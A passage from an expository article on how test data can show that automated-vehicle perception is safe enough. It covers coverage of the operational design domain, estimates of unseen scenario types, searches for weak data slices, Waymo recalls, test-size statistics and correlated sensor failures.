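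Another method draws a sphere around each data point and measures how much of the ODD the spheres fill. Stefani and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%. Kernel density estimation replaces each point with a smooth hill and adds up the hills, so that valleys mark conditions with little data. It finds sparsely covered areas better than a hull does, but engineers still have to choose the width of the hills.

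Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, use similar hills to define the ODD itself. Each recorded condition i gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded point and falls toward 0 with distance. The method combines the scores as

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

For example, three recorded points with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. A condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that it would exclude no more than a chosen share of held-out data, such as 10%.

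In one test, researchers removed a region from the vertical collision-avoidance data and checked whether each method would wrongly include it in the operational design domain (ODD). The convex hull included 55% of the test points in that region, and the new method included 4%. The new method's share fell to 0.6% when the researchers also supplied examples of conditions outside the ODD.

The method was much less successful at recovering the whole ODD. More than 99% of the conditions it accepted belonged to the known ODD, but it found only 59% of that ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not include the rest. A dataset will almost automatically appear to cover an ODD derived from it, so the derived ODD cannot be an independent check of coverage. Christensen and colleagues stress that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, not which conditions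 are safe. A more defensible use is to restrict the system to conditions with enough data and have the system raise a warning when it leaves them.

### From conditions to events

Rain and lighting can be recorded for a single moment, but many dangerous situations are sequences of events. For example, a motorcycle may run a red light in good weather on an ordinary street. To measure coverage of such events, testers need a list of them and a way to find them in recordings.

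In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro collected 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds each from Nuro's vehicles. They looked for 68 types of traffic conflict, using a list from a large American study of human drivers. A largely automated tool designed by experts labeled 10,000 scenes. The team used most of these to train a large model that reads images and text, which then labeled the other 80,000. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce the large model's labels from data that the vehicle's perception software had already computed.

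On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, while the large model took 69.4 seconds and a person took 10 to 15 minutes. This speed makes it practical to search a whole fleet's recordings.

The labels are not accurate enough to prove coverage on their own. If SCOUT falsely reported a type of conflict in one scene per thousand, a dataset of 90,000 scenes would appear to contain 90 examples of it even if it contained none. People can catch these errors quickly by watching a few of the reported scenes for each type. Misses are harder to find, because SCOUT may miss a conflict with a motorcycle if the vehicle's own perception software misses the motorcycle. The coverage report would then be least reliable for the events that perception handles worst.

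### Is there any scientific criterion for coverage?

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award in 2007, doubts that any of this is enough. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an interview for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, he says engineering needs a theory of coverage criteria to show that tests have covered every possible dangerous situation. He argues that conventional software has such a theory but automated driving does not, so there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe.

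Sifakis also explains that the problem is hard because engineers must verify combinations of maneuvers as well as each one separately, and the combinations are more difficult. An automated car has about 15 kinds of maneuver. Fifteen maneuvers allow 225 sequences of two and 759,375 sequences of five, without counting differences in weather or other road users. Sifakis has an interest in the subject because he advises Caocao Mobility, a ride-hailing company working on this problem for robotaxi stops.

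The best reply is that coverage criteria for driving do exist, and that Sifakis expects more from them than code coverage provides for conventional software. Criteria such as "every pair of levels appears at least once" and "every remaining combination has an example" are precise, and each gives a percentage and a list of gaps. Code coverage does not prove that a program is safe either, because a test can execute a faulty line without exposing the fault if the input happens to give the right answer. Stefani and colleagues make the same point about their own bins.

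However, this reply answers only part of the objection. Testers of conventional software can get the list of lines and branches to cover from the program and check that it is complete, but people have to write the list of driving conditions, and no calculation can confirm that they thought of everything. A conventional program also applies the same rule to every input that reaches a given branch, whereas a neural network may detect one sign in medium fog and miss a similar one beside it. Sifakis is right that no current method shows that tests have covered every dangerous situation.

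His conclusion that no scientific basis remains is too strong, because testers can also draw encounters at random from real operation and count the failures. Such a sample does not depend on a list of conditions, since unlisted conditions appear in it as often as they do on the road. It can support an upper limit on the overall failure rate if it contains enough independent encounters and if future operation resembles the period when testers collected the sample.

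## What about conditions nobody thought to list?

A dataset can contain every listed combination and still lack a condition that nobody listed. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from recordings of German highways and showed that coverage can reach 100% in certain circumstances. If none of the ten categories included objects lying on the road, the absence of mattresses and lost tires from the data would not lower that figure. The researchers left for future work the question of how complete the recordings themselves are.

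The standard ISO 21448 deals with this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It complements ISO 26262 and covers hazards that arise although no part of the car has failed. For example, a camera and its software may work exactly as designed and still not recognize a person in a carnival costume. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior:

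| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows another in dry daylight | Low sun hides a stop sign, and the developers know it |
| Unknown | A carnival float blocks the road, and the car stops | The car drives toward a person in a costume that no test included |

Once developers discover an unknown hazardous scenario, they can improve the software or restrict the ODD. They must also decide when to stop searching. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario has to be "sufficiently small". The SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this remaining risk but does not give the number or probability of such scenarios.

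### Estimating how often something new will appear

A biologist who has caught 10,000 butterflies can estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet in the collection, even without knowing how many such species there are. The method, Good–Turing estimation, needs only the number of species caught exactly once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies it to the conditions that a machine-learning system encounters in use.

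Suppose testers draw 10,000 encounters at random from a fleet's recordings and sort them into types, such as "adult crossing at a crosswalk" or "person pushing a wheelbarrow". If 40 types appear exactly once, the probability that the next encounter is of a new type is roughly

U ≈ f₁ / n = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

where f₁ is the number of types that appear once and n is the number of encounters. To see why, remove any one encounter from the sample and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. For 40 of the 10,000 encounters it does not, so 0.4% of them are new compared with the rest, and the next encounter is in almost the same position.

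The algebra gives the same result. If type i has probability pᵢ, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a type absent from the sample is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost identical when n is large. Chance still affects the estimate. If another 20 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.6%.

At 0.4%, about 400 of a fleet's 100,000 daily encounters would be of types missing from the sample. We cannot tell from the estimate whether they belong to one type or to hundreds.

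### When the estimate misleads

The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide encounters into types. If they split "person pushing something" by object, clothing and lighting, many more types will appear only once, and the estimate will rise even though the recordings are the same. Pal and colleagues showed this effect with body-worn motion sensors. They first sorted recordings by activity alone, then also by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78. With an even finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. They calculated that figure from each state's observed share of the data, which is zero for any missing state, so it is not a Good–Turing estimate.

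Recent recalls by the robotaxi company Waymo show how the choice of types can determine whether a problem counts as new. In June 2026 the company recalled its cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because some had entered closed freeway lanes. The November problem was a repeat if "closed part of a freeway" is one type, but new if construction zones and closed lanes are separate types.

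The estimate also assumes independent encounters. If testers count frames rather than encounters and each encounter lasts ten frames, no type appears exactly once, so the estimate drops to zero. The wearable data have a milder form of this problem, because one dataset comes from only two people and each five-second window overlaps the next by half.

Even separate encounters can share a cause. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a power outage in San Francisco that stalled hundreds of Waymo robotaxis at once. A sample from that night would have contained hundreds of dark traffic lights, although one from the preceding months might have contained none.

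Such an estimate also assumes that the world stays the same. A sample recorded in summer cannot be used to estimate how many new types will appear in winter. Customs differ between cities too. In Pittsburgh, for example, people reserve parking spaces with chairs.

Finally, the estimate does not measure severity. The 0.4% might consist of harmless oddities or of people lying in the road. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each type by the harm it could cause, but nobody can weight a type they haven't thought of. Testers must also recognize a new type when they see one. An automatic labeler with a fixed list, such as SCOUT, will put an unfamiliar event into an existing category or into none.

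### Does the data ever stop adding anything?

Another approach is to plot how much each additional hour of recording changes the picture and to look for the point where the curve flattens. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, did this with about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. They described each event by its average deceleration, the loss of speed and the final speed, and estimated how these values are distributed. Their measure of incompleteness approximates the expected squared difference between the estimated distribution f̂ and the true one f:

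E[∫ (f(x) − f̂(x))² dx]

The true distribution is unknown, so the researchers approximated the error from the data. It fell as they added events, and they fitted a curve under each of two assumptions:

| Assumption | Error after n events | Events needed for 0.003 | Events needed for 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration is independent of the two speeds | 0.017 × n^−0.26 | 800 | 54,000 |
| All three values may depend on each other | 0.019 × n^−0.18 | 28,000 | 12.7 million |

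The last column extends the published curves to 0.001, the level the researchers consider necessary for analyzing edge cases. At the study's rate of braking, the two figures correspond to about 1,200 and 270,000 hours of driving. Both lie far beyond the data, so neither is a reliable target. The gap between them shows that the answer depends mainly on the assumed relationship among the three values.

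The curve also describes variety within a type already on the list. After a million braking events, engineers might know the distribution of braking very well without having recorded any car driving the wrong way. De Gelder and colleagues compare the search for missing scenario classes to the biologists' problem of unseen species, but they do not attempt to solve it in their 2019 study.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

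Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, used an example to show why finding and fixing problems may not be enough. He compared two cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers test for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
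| Average distance between two surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Result of fixing every kind seen | with luck, no surprises remain | one surprise every 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, the engineers fix about a thousand problems and the car becomes only 1% safer. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of very rare events that together account for much of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that a heavy tail could make it too expensive to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 addresses.

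The two cases produce the same number of surprises, so the failure rate alone cannot distinguish them, but the number of kinds that appear only once can. The Good–Turing method uses that number to estimate the share of future surprises that would be of a new kind. The estimate is close to zero in the first case and 990 / 1,000, or about 99%, in the second. A company with a log of surprises could do this calculation itself, provided that it defined the kinds before counting them.

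Koopman's example shows what a heavy tail would do but not that driving has one, and his slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The best argument for a heavy tail is that ordinary things can combine in a vast number of ways. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two scenes made up of familiar objects. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and in the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole. The car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign.

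He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and concludes that, unless equipment is defective, every mistake by an automated vehicle involves one. That makes the claim true by definition. It also hides a difference that matters to testers, between failures on rare objects and failures on common ones. A detector can miss objects that were common in its training data, and collecting more rare scenes would not expose that fault.

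### How software searches for weak slices

Some conditions are in the recordings but not on anyone's list, and software can search for those in which a detector does badly. In one method, a neural network converts each object the detector missed or falsely detected into several hundred numbers, called features, which are similar for objects that look alike. A clustering program then groups errors with similar features. A person, or a vision-language model that can interpret both images and text, describes what the members of each group share.

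In *VISLIX* (2025), experts used such groups to examine a car detector. The errors in one group occurred mainly at an airport, and other examples led an expert to suspect that snow or branches on top of cars affected the detector. Some apparent errors were cars the annotators had not labeled.

A cluster may also have no clear meaning. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with attributes that experts choose from the ODD, such as clothing color. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tags each pedestrian with these attributes. Another program then searches for combinations of tags for which the perception model makes many errors.

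CLIP makes mistakes, so the researchers correct for them. Let a be the share of tagged objects that really have the attribute, and b the share of untagged objects that really lack it. If the detector misses a share m₁ of the tagged objects and m₀ of the untagged ones, its true miss rate for objects with the attribute is

m = (b × m₁ − (1 − a) × m₀) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose 70% of the pedestrians tagged "dark clothing" are wearing it, and 95% of the untagged pedestrians are not. If the detector misses 20% of the tagged pedestrians and 6% of the untagged ones, the corrected miss rate for dark clothing is 26%. The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The researchers found that this assumption does not always hold, and it is least likely to hold for people who are hard to see. The method also uses only the attributes on the experts' list, so it can find unexpected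 combinations of those attributes but not an attribute the experts left out.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond a fixed list of conditions. The system, developed at Apple, prompts a language model for hypotheses about what causes failures and derives others from descriptions of the images. A typical hypothesis is "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object matches the hypothesis, from 0 to 1. The system keeps the hypothesis if the detector's error rate rises with this score.

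### How often is a discovered slice real?

To answer this, the researchers needed images on which the models' weaknesses were already known. Three experts studied the errors of four detectors on photographs, road scenes and pictures of faces, and defined 21 weak slices for detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the objects in these slices and in a similar set for another task. The table compares the new system with *HiBug2* (2025), which searches combinations of tags.

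| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slices reported | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share related to one of the experts' slices | 74% | 36% |
| Share of the experts' slices found | 90% | 71% |

About three in four of the new system's slices were therefore real, and about 27 were false. With HiBug2, engineers would have had to check more than 2,300 false ones.

Even the better figure is probably optimistic. The language model that judged whether each reported slice was related to an expert's slice had also helped to write the GH-ESD hypotheses. The test also excluded all errors outside the experts' slices, whereas a real detector makes many errors that fit no pattern.

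Such systems are usually scored by precision at 10, which leaves this question open. Under the definition in *CB-SLICE* (2026), testers match each true slice with the reported slice that fits it best, then calculate the share of that reported slice's top ten objects that belong to the true slice. GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 0.63. Because only the best match counts, reporting thousands of false slices as well does not lower a system's score.

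Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, while those from the images scored only 0.21. Together they scored 0.73. Most of the success therefore came from difficulties that a knowledgeable person could have listed in advance.

Some slices will also look weak by chance. If a detector performed equally well everywhere and engineers tested 3,666 slices at the usual 5% level, about 183 would look weak. Retesting those on new recordings would leave about nine, but the recordings must contain enough examples of each slice. Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether their detectors struggled with cars largely hidden by trees, because too few images showed such cars. They also acknowledge that this kind of search cannot reveal a failure that the test data do not contain.

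### Searching the fleet

Engineers can use a confirmed slice to look for similar recordings. Zhang and colleagues searched a large set of training photographs for bicycles partly hidden by people and gave these images more weight in further training. The detector's average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after further training on all bicycle images equally. In a fleet, software can compare the features of a missed object with those of millions of stored image regions. The search works only if the network gives similar features to similar cases. A search for a crouching person will return mostly bushes if the network represents the person much like a bush.

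Software can look for conditions that have not yet caused an error by flagging scenes whose features lie far from all training examples. This might catch a flooded street but miss a damp road without puddles, which falls between the familiar cases of wet and dry. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* mentions disagreement between two different autopilots in the same vehicle as another signal. It can expose a case that only one of them handles badly, but not a mistake that both make. Both signals are also weak for Koopman's construction worker, since the person, the pole and the sign are all common.

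### Three failures on the road

American law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the remedy for a robotaxi is usually new software. Three of Waymo's recalls show where such failures arose.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* describes how a car could hit a pole if three conditions coincided. First, the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface. Second, the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. Third, the pole lay in the car's intended path. The fault was in perception, together with a gap in the map, but the perception system had detected the pole, so a test of detection recall would have counted it as found.

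Engineers could have found the error in earlier recordings, without any collision, by listing every pole the fleet had passed and looking for low damage scores. If each of the other two conditions for a collision held for 1% of poles, and the three conditions were independent, low scores would have been 10,000 times as common as collisions.

Another recall concerned towed vehicles. NHTSA (2024) counted 444 affected robotaxis, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* attributes the risk to incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. The collision could still have happened even if a detector had located the towed vehicle perfectly. Engineers can test predictions without human labels, because a recording shows where each vehicle went during the next few seconds. If the fleet had recorded towed vehicles whose motion it predicted badly, sorting the recorded drives by prediction error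 would probably have put those drives near the top.

In the third failure, on April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA (2026) describes software that may let the car slow down and then drive into standing water, and lists 3,791 affected vehicles. The slowing suggests the software had detected something unusual. It may then have misjudged the depth, a perception error, or continued despite the water, a planning error. Recordings of ordinary puddles could have shown whether the cars slowed and drove on. Engineers would have needed recordings with measured depths to test whether the cars could tell shallow water from deep.

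Poles, tow trucks and floods are familiar enough to appear on a careful list of road conditions. In each of the three recalls, the software had probably detected the object or hazard but misjudged its importance, its motion or the right response. Three recalls by one company can't show what is typical, but they are a good reason to trace each recorded object from detection to the planned path, as well as to search for objects that nobody has seen before.

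## How much test data is enough?

Testers can put a tighter upper limit on a detector's miss rate by drawing more encounters at random. A stop-sign detector, for example, might need to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 signs, where a miss means failing to find the sign in time for the vehicle to stop.

### The limit after a perfect test

If the detector misses each sign with probability p, and the encounters are independent, it finds all n signs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

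(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive the same rule in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* and show that 99.99% confidence raises the multiplier from 3 to 9.2, which would mean 92,000 encounters.

Every miss makes the test longer:

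| Misses | 95% upper limit | Encounters needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,100 |

With one miss in 30,000 encounters, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 1.6 in 10,000, and the detector fails. The testers can't then extend the test to 47,400 encounters, because a detector with exactly the maximum allowed miss rate would have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would be 7.6% instead of 5%. They have to choose the length of the test and the number of misses they will accept before they start.

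A short test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 1 sign in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. It has a 57% chance of passing a test of 105,100 encounters that allows up to five misses.

### Frames, streets and days

At 10 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but misses tend to persist from one frame to the next. If m results each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

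(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the second factor the design effect. It is 1 for independent results. For an approach with 58 frames and a correlation of 0.8, it is 1 + 57 × 0.8 = 46.6, so the 58 frames provide about as much information on the average miss rate as 58 / 46.6 = 1.2 independent frames. A test of 30,000 such frames covers 517 signs and is equivalent to about 640 independent frames. If the test has no misses, it supports an upper limit of roughly 1 in 215 on the miss rate. The formula was made for averages and is only a rough guide to rare misses.

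In their estimates, Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains after the car has driven 10 meters. That is too optimistic for a sign behind a branch, which may stay hidden for most of an 80-meter approach. A safety argument that starts from single frames instead of encounters needs an extra step, which *The missing link* (2021) calls a linking expression. This expression uses the error rates for single frames to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence, such as repeated position errors that lead to a wrong speed estimate for an oncoming car.

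Separate encounters can be related too. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists similar streets and drives in opposite directions along the same road among the reasons driving data are repetitive. Encounters from the same day share the weather, and those from the same car share any smear on its camera. Suppose 30,000 encounters come from 100 drives with 300 encounters each, and the correlation within a drive is only 0.05. The design effect is about 16, so the test is equivalent to about 1,900 independent encounters. Testers can estimate the correlation only if the detector missed some signs.

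When there are misses, testers can allow for the clustering by resampling whole drives. Suppose the 100 drives contain 30 misses, ten in each of three drives. A program picks 100 drives at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the miss rate. It does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results run from 0 to 0.23%. Treating the 30 misses as independent gives a narrower range, 0.07% to 0.14%. The lower end of zero is wrong, since the detector did miss signs, and three bad drives are too few for a precise answer. If no drive contains a miss, every resample gives zero and the method cannot produce an upper limit. Testers can then count drives instead of signs, but 100 clean drives show only that fewer than 3% of drives contain a miss. If several drives share a car or a town, testers should resample cars or towns.

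A long clean record can become less convincing as it grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models a classifier whose result on each input may depend on the previous one, and calculates the lowest confidence in the classifier that an assessor could justify. If the assessor had any doubt that results were independent, this confidence first rose with the number of clean results and then fell toward zero. A very long clean run can come from a good classifier or from a long stretch of easy conditions. This is a worst case, and the fall comes later if the doubt is small.

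### A limit for every combination

The stop-sign example had 1,728 combinations of conditions. A detector can meet a limit on its average miss rate and still be very bad in one of them. If testers spread 30,000 encounters evenly across the combinations, each gets about 17. Even if the detector misses no signs in these tests, it could still miss 16% of the signs in any one combination.

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in one combination requires 299 encounters without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. All 1,728 combinations require about 517,000. Each combination still has a 5% risk of a false pass, so if the detector's miss rate were exactly 1% in every combination, about 86 would pass by chance. Keeping the risk of any false pass at 5% requires 1,040 encounters without a miss per combination, or 1.8 million in all.

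Even a good detector would do poorly on such a test. If it had a miss rate of 0.1% everywhere, a tenth of the allowed rate, it would still miss at least one sign in about 447 of the 1,728 combinations when tested on 299 encounters of each. Finding the encounters is also hard. If a combination occurs in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, random driving would need about 30 million encounters to include 299 of it.

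Statistical models can reduce these numbers by using data from each combination of conditions to help estimate performance in others. The simplest model gives each level of each condition its own effect and adds the effects up. It has 16 numbers to estimate instead of 1,728, but it assumes that fog and damage together make a sign no harder to find than the sum of their separate effects. Adding an effect for every pair of levels raises the count to 109 and still leaves out effects that arise only when three or more conditions combine.

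A hierarchical model treats the combinations' miss rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the data. Suppose the rates average 0.5% and vary so that this distribution is equivalent to 199 extra clean encounters for each combination. The upper limit on a combination's miss rate after n clean encounters is then about 3 / (n + 199), so 100 encounters per combination are enough, or 172,800 in all.

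The saving depends on the assumption that nothing sets one combination apart from the rest. If the average rate were 0.2%, the credit could be 499 clean encounters, and a combination would pass without being tested. The credit also makes bad results look better. With a credit of 199 encounters, three misses in 100 give an estimate of 1.3% instead of 3%. Testers therefore need direct evidence for combinations that experts expect to be unusually hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

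### The cost of enriching a test set

Testers who add extra rare cases can weight the results back to everyday proportions, but the overall limit becomes weaker. In the specification by Kuwajima and colleagues, the shares of the four conditions range from 40% for fine days to 10% for rainy nights. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pedestrians in each of the four conditions, and the detector finds them all. If condition k has a share wₖ and nₖ encounters, the 95% upper limit on the weighted miss rate is

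3 × max(wₖ / nₖ) = 3 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.12%

The maximum appears because all the undetected risk could lie in the condition with the fewest tests relative to its everyday share, here fine days. A set of 4,000 pedestrians in everyday proportions would give a lower overall limit, 3 / 4,000 = 0.075%, but the enriched set lowers the limit for rainy nights from 0.75% to 0.3%.

### Using the same test set again

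Suppose a team tests twenty releases, each on new data and each with exactly the permitted miss rate. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Repeated tests on the same data are worse if developers see the missed signs, so verification data should stay hidden from developers.

Testers can safely reuse a test set if they reveal only whether each release passed. Until one passes, the developers learn only that each release failed, so they cannot tailor the next one to the images. For ten planned releases, the testers allow each one a tenth of the 5% risk. The factor of 3 becomes −ln(0.005) = 5.3, and one set of 53,000 encounters is enough to test all ten. Developers can study misses in their internal test data, but if they see misses from the verification set, the 5% limit on risk no longer holds.

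### Starting from a prior belief

The 95% in these calculations means that a detector exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the detector meets the limit. To calculate that probability, testers must also state how likely they thought it was, before the test, that the detector met the limit. Bayesian statistics starts from this belief, called the prior, and updates it with the test results.

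The choice of prior matters most when there are few or no misses. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares several priors for the death rate of automated cars. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gives almost exactly the classical answer. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on very low and very high rates.

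The researchers object that a complete prior contains assumptions nobody can justify. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks only for a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. It then finds the prior that fits this belief and leads to the least confidence. After n clean results, the worst prior puts the good case exactly at the goal and the bad case just above the limit p. If θ is the initial confidence in the goal, the final confidence in the limit is

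θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table shows how much failure-free evidence is needed for 95% confidence, first for the detector's limit of 1 in 10,000 and then for the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In both cases, the goal is a hundred times stricter than the limit.

| Starting point | Stop-sign encounters | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test or uniform prior | 30,000 | 275 million |
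| Jeffreys prior | 19,200 | 176 million |
| 90% confident that the goal is met | 7,500 | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the goal is met | 52,000 | 476 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of seven even though the tests are identical, so it matters where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, or from the record of similar systems. Neither helps much with a machine-learned detector on its own, because its quality is hard to know before the test. A developer who claims 90% confidence in a detector should show how often earlier detectors with the same kind of evidence met their goals.

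A strong prior also increases the extra testing needed after a failure. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the 90% prior requires about 186 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one death raises this to 3.9 billion, about 21 times as many. With a uniform prior, one death raises the requirement only from about 730 million to 1.15 billion. The increase is so large because the 90% prior allows the good case to be a nearly perfect car, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, and a death is then almost proof of the bad case. That floor is a guess, and if the researchers had set it at one death in 10¹² miles, the same formula would give 2.2 billion.

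Salako and Muhammad found that the type of failure also matters. They considered a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm. After about 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, an assessor who knew which type had occurred needed some 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence. That was about a thousand times as many as for an assessor who knew only that the monitor had failed. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of clean decisions was enough. If the assessor had believed that the monitor might never miss a danger, for instance, one observed miss would rule that possibility out. The numbers are illustrative, but a record that counts failures without separating missed signs from false detections can make a detector look better than the full evidence would.

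### What carries over to a new release

All these calculations apply to one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each new version needs some road testing of its own. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a new version B needs when the previous version, A, has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, it needs 19 million, and at 80%, it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million that A needed because the assessor was 90% confident that A met its goal but is only 80% confident that B is no worse than A.

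Retraining can have unexpected effects, so 99% confidence would be hard to defend without evidence. For perception, engineers can get that evidence by replaying the same recordings through both releases. Suppose fleet tests have shown with 95% confidence that the old release misses fewer than 1 sign in 10,000. The new release then runs on 3 million recorded encounters that nobody used for training, and it finds every sign that the old one found. This shows, also with 95% confidence, that new misses are rarer than 1 in a million. Adding the two limits puts the new release's miss rate below 1.01 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. People need to check only the encounters where the releases give different results, which makes a test of this size practical. The encounters must still be independent, and the result does not cover a new camera or a new city.

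### Do two sensors fail together?

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 sign in 10,000, and the car needs only one of them to find it. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same sign once in 100 million encounters. Testing for that rate directly would take 300 million encounters, but it would be enough to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 for each sensor. That would take about 37,000 encounters per sensor, with 95% confidence in both results together.

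If the misses have a correlation ρ, however, both sensors fail with probability

P ≈ ρp + p²

If each sensor misses 1 in 10,000 encounters (p) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.01, both miss about 1 in a million, a hundred times the rate if their misses were independent. The joint rate is about the same if 1% of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as truck spray covering both sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues show that testing for a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For a target miss rate of 1 in 100 million, it takes roughly 270 million encounters.

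They also measured the correlation between the errors of small networks that classified handwritten letters and tiny photographs. It was 0.71 to 0.74 for networks with the same training data and 0.57 to 0.66 for networks with separate data. Changing a network's structure made almost no difference. These networks are very different from a car's sensors, but the result is a reason not to treat two networks on one camera as independent.

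Measurements on driving data are more relevant. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labeled objects from nuScenes and recorded which of them found each object. The last column is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss an object if their misses were independent.

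| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

At every distance, the detectors missed the same object more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.40 overall and 0.16 within 10 meters. If the 0.16 correlation also held for two sensors that each miss 1 sign in 10,000, both would miss the same sign about once in 62,000 encounters.

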